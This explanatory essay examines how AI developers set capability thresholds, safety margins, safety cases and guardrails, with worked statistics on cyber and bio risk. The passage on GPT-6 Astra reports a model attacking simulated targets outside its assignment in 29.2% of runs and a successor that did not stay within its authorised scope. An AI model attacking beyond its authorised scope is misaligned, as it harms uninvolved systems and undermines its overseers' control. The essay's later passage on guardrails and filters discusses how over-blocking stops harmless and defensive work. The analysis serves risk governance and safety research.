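Most AI developers decide whether to release a model by testing what it can do, not by estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, at which a developer promises to add safeguards or hold the model back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this approach with American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must not happen more than once in a billion flight hours.

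### Why developers limit capabilities

A developer can test a model's abilities before release, but it has no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability. The probability also depends on things the developer does not control, such as how many people want to attack a power grid and how well the grid's owners defend it. A developer can apply a limit on capabilities without estimating these factors, but the limit does not account for them. If the number of skilled attackers using a model rose tenfold, the expected harm would rise about tenfold, but the model's test scores would stay the same.

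Better tests remove surprisingly little of the uncertainty. Suppose testers know a model's hacking ability to within an error factor of two, but analysts know its effect on real attacks only to within a factor of five and the number of attackers to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent and lognormal, the error factor for the risk is

exp(√(ln²2 + ln²5 + ln²3)) ≈ 7.9.

A perfect test of hacking ability would reduce it only to 7.0.

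Many companies also describe their limits too loosely to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies against practice in industries such as nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The grades cover the written policies, which may differ from what the companies do, and some companies have since rewritten them.

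A compromise is to use risk estimates to set capability thresholds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) describes tiers that each have their own required safeguards and are based on a system's expected harm, which someone still has to calculate.

### An expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempted the calculation to find a minimum standard for all companies. For each kind of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They subtracted the result without AI from the result with AI, then adjusted for who could use the model.

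They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they estimated that it would add $67.9 billion a year. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risks. Since the estimate is proportional to the starting figure, the access restrictions needed to meet the limit are easy to work out:

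| Yearly cost of cybercrime without AI | Extra harm if anyone can use the model | Share of that exposure the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $136 billion | 0.7% |

Unrestricted access fails in every row, so a tenfold uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime does not change that result. It is much less clear whether access for vetted customers would pass, because nobody has measured how much vetting and monitoring reduce exposure. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs illustrative and did not carry the uncertainty in those inputs through the calculation.

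Another weakness of the $1 billion comparison is that California's figure is for damage from a single incident, while the estimate is a yearly total. About 73% of that total comes from phishing and other common, mostly small crimes, so a model could exceed the limit without making any one disaster more likely. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented half the extra harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

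For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a limit, but they identified a way that analysts can underestimate the risk. An attacker has to complete several stages, so analysts multiply the chances of success at each one. This can understate the risk if there is more than one way to complete a stage. If there are three independent ways to obtain a pathogen and each has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 14%. For AI that automates AI research, they based their limit on the speed of progress, not expected harm.

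Even their cyber limit doesn't depend on the dollar figures. They propose extra safeguards as soon as a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, because no model had done so before 2026.

### What ten test runs can show

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six of ten. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview had found three of ten. With so few attempts, the results are consistent with a wide range of true success rates:

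| Completions in ten attempts | True rates consistent with the result (95% classical confidence) | Does the proposed limit apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 3% to 56% | Yes |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes |

Anterola and colleagues apply the limit when the lower end of the range is above zero, so that the decision doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw". But with their method, one completed attack always lifts the lower end above zero, so their rule is the same as requiring safeguards after any completed attack.

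A more serious problem for safety is that a dangerous model can pass. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts and so passing the test. An attacker who can try hundreds of times would be almost as likely to succeed with that model as with one that had failed the test. A cautious rule would use the upper end of the range and require safeguards until the tests had ruled out a rate of, say, 5%. Ruling that out with 95% confidence takes 59 attempts without a success, the same number as in the reactor engineers' 95/95 rule.

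Even 59 failures would apply only to the conditions of the test. Success rates on this attack rise as a model gets more computing time, and researchers have not found a point where the improvement stops. A model that fails every attempt in the test may succeed for an attacker who gives it more computing time.

### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also use other suitable methods, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

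The Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, recognises the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. A developer that signs it must do the following:

1. Define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explain why they keep the risk acceptable.
2. Describe the safeguards that each tier would require.
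3. Estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far, and state the uncertainties.
4. Compare each risk with its criteria, leaving a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.

The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and allow for three sources of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example when someone gives it better tools. The tests may not have brought out everything it can do. Safeguards may fail, or users may get around them. The Code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as a consideration, which is close to the question of how often careful arguments turn out to be wrong.

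The Code does not set the size of the margin, and a developer could justify very different figures from the same evidence. For example, later improvements could double the risk, weak testing could have understated it by a factor of 1.5, and failing safeguards could triple it. Multiplying these factors gives a margin of nine. The combined margin is only 3.9 if the factors are the 95th percentiles of independent errors that are equally likely to go in either direction. This assumption is too generous because later improvements and weak testing nearly always mean that the true risk is higher than the estimate. A developer should therefore raise the estimate to correct for them before adding a margin for the remaining uncertainty.

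CSET, the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, points out that developers also choose their own acceptable level of risk. A company with a risk limit ten times too high and a threefold margin would accept more risk than one with the right limit and no margin. A regulator who checked only for a margin would prefer the riskier company. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left out the margin.

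California's law has a similar gap. It allows penalties when a developer breaks its own safety policy but sets no common limit, so a developer that promises less is less exposed to penalties.

### Buffers and precautionary classification

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below the capability level that concerns it, so that early-warning tests should flag a model before it becomes dangerous. This buffer has to cover both errors in the test and progress before the next one. Suppose a company tests every six months and the relevant ability doubles every four months, which is roughly how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing, according to recent estimates. The ability would grow by a factor of 2.8 between tests. If a test could also understate the ability by a factor of two, the threshold would have to be less than a fifth of the dangerous level. With the 89-day doubling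 time that the research organisation METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it would have to be about an eighth.

OpenAI and Anthropic have instead treated some models as dangerous before they were sure the models were. OpenAI's policy has two risk levels, High and Critical. In 2025, it applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These decisions put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, as the 59-attempt rule does.

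This approach still leaves companies free to decide what their own words mean. Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave significant help if the wording was taken literally. It decided that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. In June 2026, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but again concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

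Anthropic may be right about the risk in both cases. But when a company interprets the limit after seeing the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether any safety margin was left. Cyber capability is even harder to judge from outside because Anthropic's 2026 policy, as Anterola and colleagues read it, has no cyber threshold. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated attack, but only GPT-5.5 was subject to a formal limit.

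### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

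On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

"Cannot rule out" could describe a 2% or a 60% chance that Astra was Critical, and the right response may differ. If precautions impose a burden of one unit and would prevent an expected loss of 20 units from a Critical model, they are worthwhile when the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 5%. OpenAI's caution in August looks sensible in hindsight, but one case cannot show whether its rule would also impose burdensome precautions on many harmless models.

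The September rating settled only part of the uncertainty about risk. If OpenAI had thought in August that Astra had an even chance of being Critical, becoming certain of it would at most double the estimated risk. But the chance that its safeguards fail could easily be uncertain by a factor of ten. A developer that treats a model as dangerous has to show that the safeguards are strong instead of proving that the model is weak.

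A capability rating also doesn't measure what a model tends to do without being asked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web (September 2026), the model carried out a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models with the same hacking ability could differ this much in how often they misuse it. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

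### A safety case that leaves out the uncertainty

Developers increasingly justify such decisions with safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one kind of argument with an invented business system whose owner accepts a risk score of up to 0.25. Tests and field data give a score of 0.18, so the owner considers the system acceptable.

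The example gives no uncertainty for the score. Suppose the true value could be twice or half the estimate, with a 90% chance of being in that range. On a lognormal distribution:

1. The standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is ln(2)/1.645, or 0.42.
2. The limit is ln(0.25/0.18), or 0.33, above the estimate on that scale, which is 0.78 standard deviations.
3. The chance that the true value is above the limit is therefore about 22%.

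The mean is about 0.20, so the system still passes if the mean has to meet the limit. It fails a 95% confidence rule because its 95th percentile is 0.36. To pass that rule, it would need either a score of 0.125 or evidence good enough to reduce the error factor from 2 to about 1.4.

Repeated testing makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer's systems all have a true score of 0.30, which is above the limit. With the same measurement error, each has a 33% chance of scoring below 0.25. If the developer tests three versions and releases any that passes, the chance that at least one unsafe version passes is 70%. A reviewer who sees only the successful test could not know this.

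Lee and colleagues meant the example to show a form of reasoning, and elsewhere they recommend carrying uncertainty through the calculation and examining the worst case. Even then, someone has to define what the score means. A score of 0.25 with no unit could be the probability that a document contains an error, which might be tolerable, or the probability of a fatal accident, which would not be.

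In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise the broader objection that developers usually begin safety cases for advanced AI when the model is finished. Aircraft engineers make design decisions that reduce known hazards and record their reasons as they go, rather than inferring that an engine is safe only because it passed its tests. A case written just before release can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

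Starting earlier would help with hazards that engineers can identify. But Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit AI at all while so many of its hazards are unknown or hard to model, because a well-organised argument may give false reassurance about hazards it leaves out. If they are right, a safety case is more useful for showing that a model is not ready than for showing that it is.

### How people misread weak evidence

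*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks like those needed to reconstruct a virus. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

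With only nine successes in total, the result is consistent with AI nearly tripling the chance of completing the sequence or cutting it by more than three-quarters, so it doesn't prove that AI doesn't help novices. If AI had truly doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 70% of the time.

The researchers also combined the results for individual tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Reporting only the upper bound of 2.62 would be as misleading as reporting only that the effect was not significant. If the uncertainty is lognormal, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped and a 13% chance that it at least doubled the success rate.

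These differences grow when someone has to complete several tasks. Suppose an attacker needs four steps and has a 30% chance at each without AI, for an overall chance of 0.8%. If AI has the same effect on every step, the overall chance could be:

| Effect of AI on each step | Chance of completing all four steps |
|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 0.2% |
| 1.4 times | 3% |
| 2.62 times | 38% |

The trial is therefore not enough evidence for a company that needs to show that AI adds little to the risk, or for a critic arguing that it adds a lot. It also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed.

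Tests of the models themselves can be just as hard to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In May 2026 it put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and cautioned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In June it published widely differing figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and warned that they were not robust.

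"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound on ability, but showing that a model is below a safety limit requires an upper bound. If a policy required extra safeguards at 40 hours, a model with a result of "at least 16 hours" could be just past 16 hours or far above 40. A reader who took 16 as the estimate would see a comfortable margin that METR had not reported.

### Refusing whatever might plausibly cause harm

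*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter way to handle such doubts, using a guardrail that would check each of an AI system's actions before the system carries it out. The guardrail would consider every hypothesis about the world that is still plausible enough given the evidence, and reject the action if harm were too likely under any of them.

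Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 99.9% and implies a one-in-a-million chance of harm from an action, while another has a probability of 0.1% and implies a 10% chance. The mean chance of harm is about 1 in 10,000, so a rule based on the mean allows the action if the limit is 1 in 1,000. With the same limit, the cautious rule rejects the action if the guardrail includes hypotheses with a probability as low as 0.1%, and allows the action if the cutoff is 1%.

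A low cutoff makes a guardrail less likely to discard the true hypothesis because of misleading evidence. If the guardrail initially assigns that hypothesis a probability of at least 1% and updates correctly, that probability has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.01%. A guardrail that checks against every hypothesis above 0.01% therefore has at least a 99% chance of always including the true one. This holds only if the guardrail included the true hypothesis from the start, which nobody can guarantee for harms not yet imagined.

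The guardrail will also stop many harmless actions. If each harmless action has an independent 5% chance of being rejected, a task that takes 50 of them has only an 8% chance of finishing without a false alarm. Operators may then switch the guardrail off or approve flagged actions without reading the warnings.

Companies run into similar problems when they treat a model as dangerous whenever they cannot rule it out. Filters that block attackers also block people trying to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and restrictions on biology can delay medical research. If every new model gets the same precautionary label, users can no longer tell from the label which models need the most care. These problems are reasons to choose the cutoff openly and to target safeguards at the most dangerous requests. They are weaker reasons to wait for proof of danger, because a company can easily remove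 a filter later but cannot recall model weights it has published.

### Judging only the added risk

Some developers respond to accusations of carelessness by pointing to marginal risk, the difference their model makes compared with some baseline. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, withholding a new one deprives users of some benefit and may protect nobody. This fits the principle that a regulator should compare the risks of acting and not acting. European transport rules use a similar idea when they require a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces.

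If the baseline moves with each release, small increases in risk can compound. Suppose each new model may carry up to 10% more risk than the one before, because testers cannot reliably detect a smaller difference. After ten releases, the risk could be 2.6 times the original, even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem and note that companies use different baselines, including their own previous models and those of their competitors.

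When each company counts only the risk it adds to that from competitors, some risk can also go uncounted. If five companies each assume that the other four will release a dangerous model anyway, each can conclude that its own model would add almost no risk, and all five release one. Anthropic moved some way towards this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company acting alone may be unable to lower the total risk, but that is an argument for a common limit, which a company can't set by measuring only the risk it adds.

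A fixed baseline prevents the gradual drift. For biological threats, OpenAI compares the help a model gives to what the tools available in 2021 could provide, so a dangerous model released by a rival in 2026 does not make the next one look safer. The comparison gets harder each year, as fewer people remember or can reproduce what was possible without AI. It also measures only the increase since 2021, and someone still has to decide how large an increase is acceptable.
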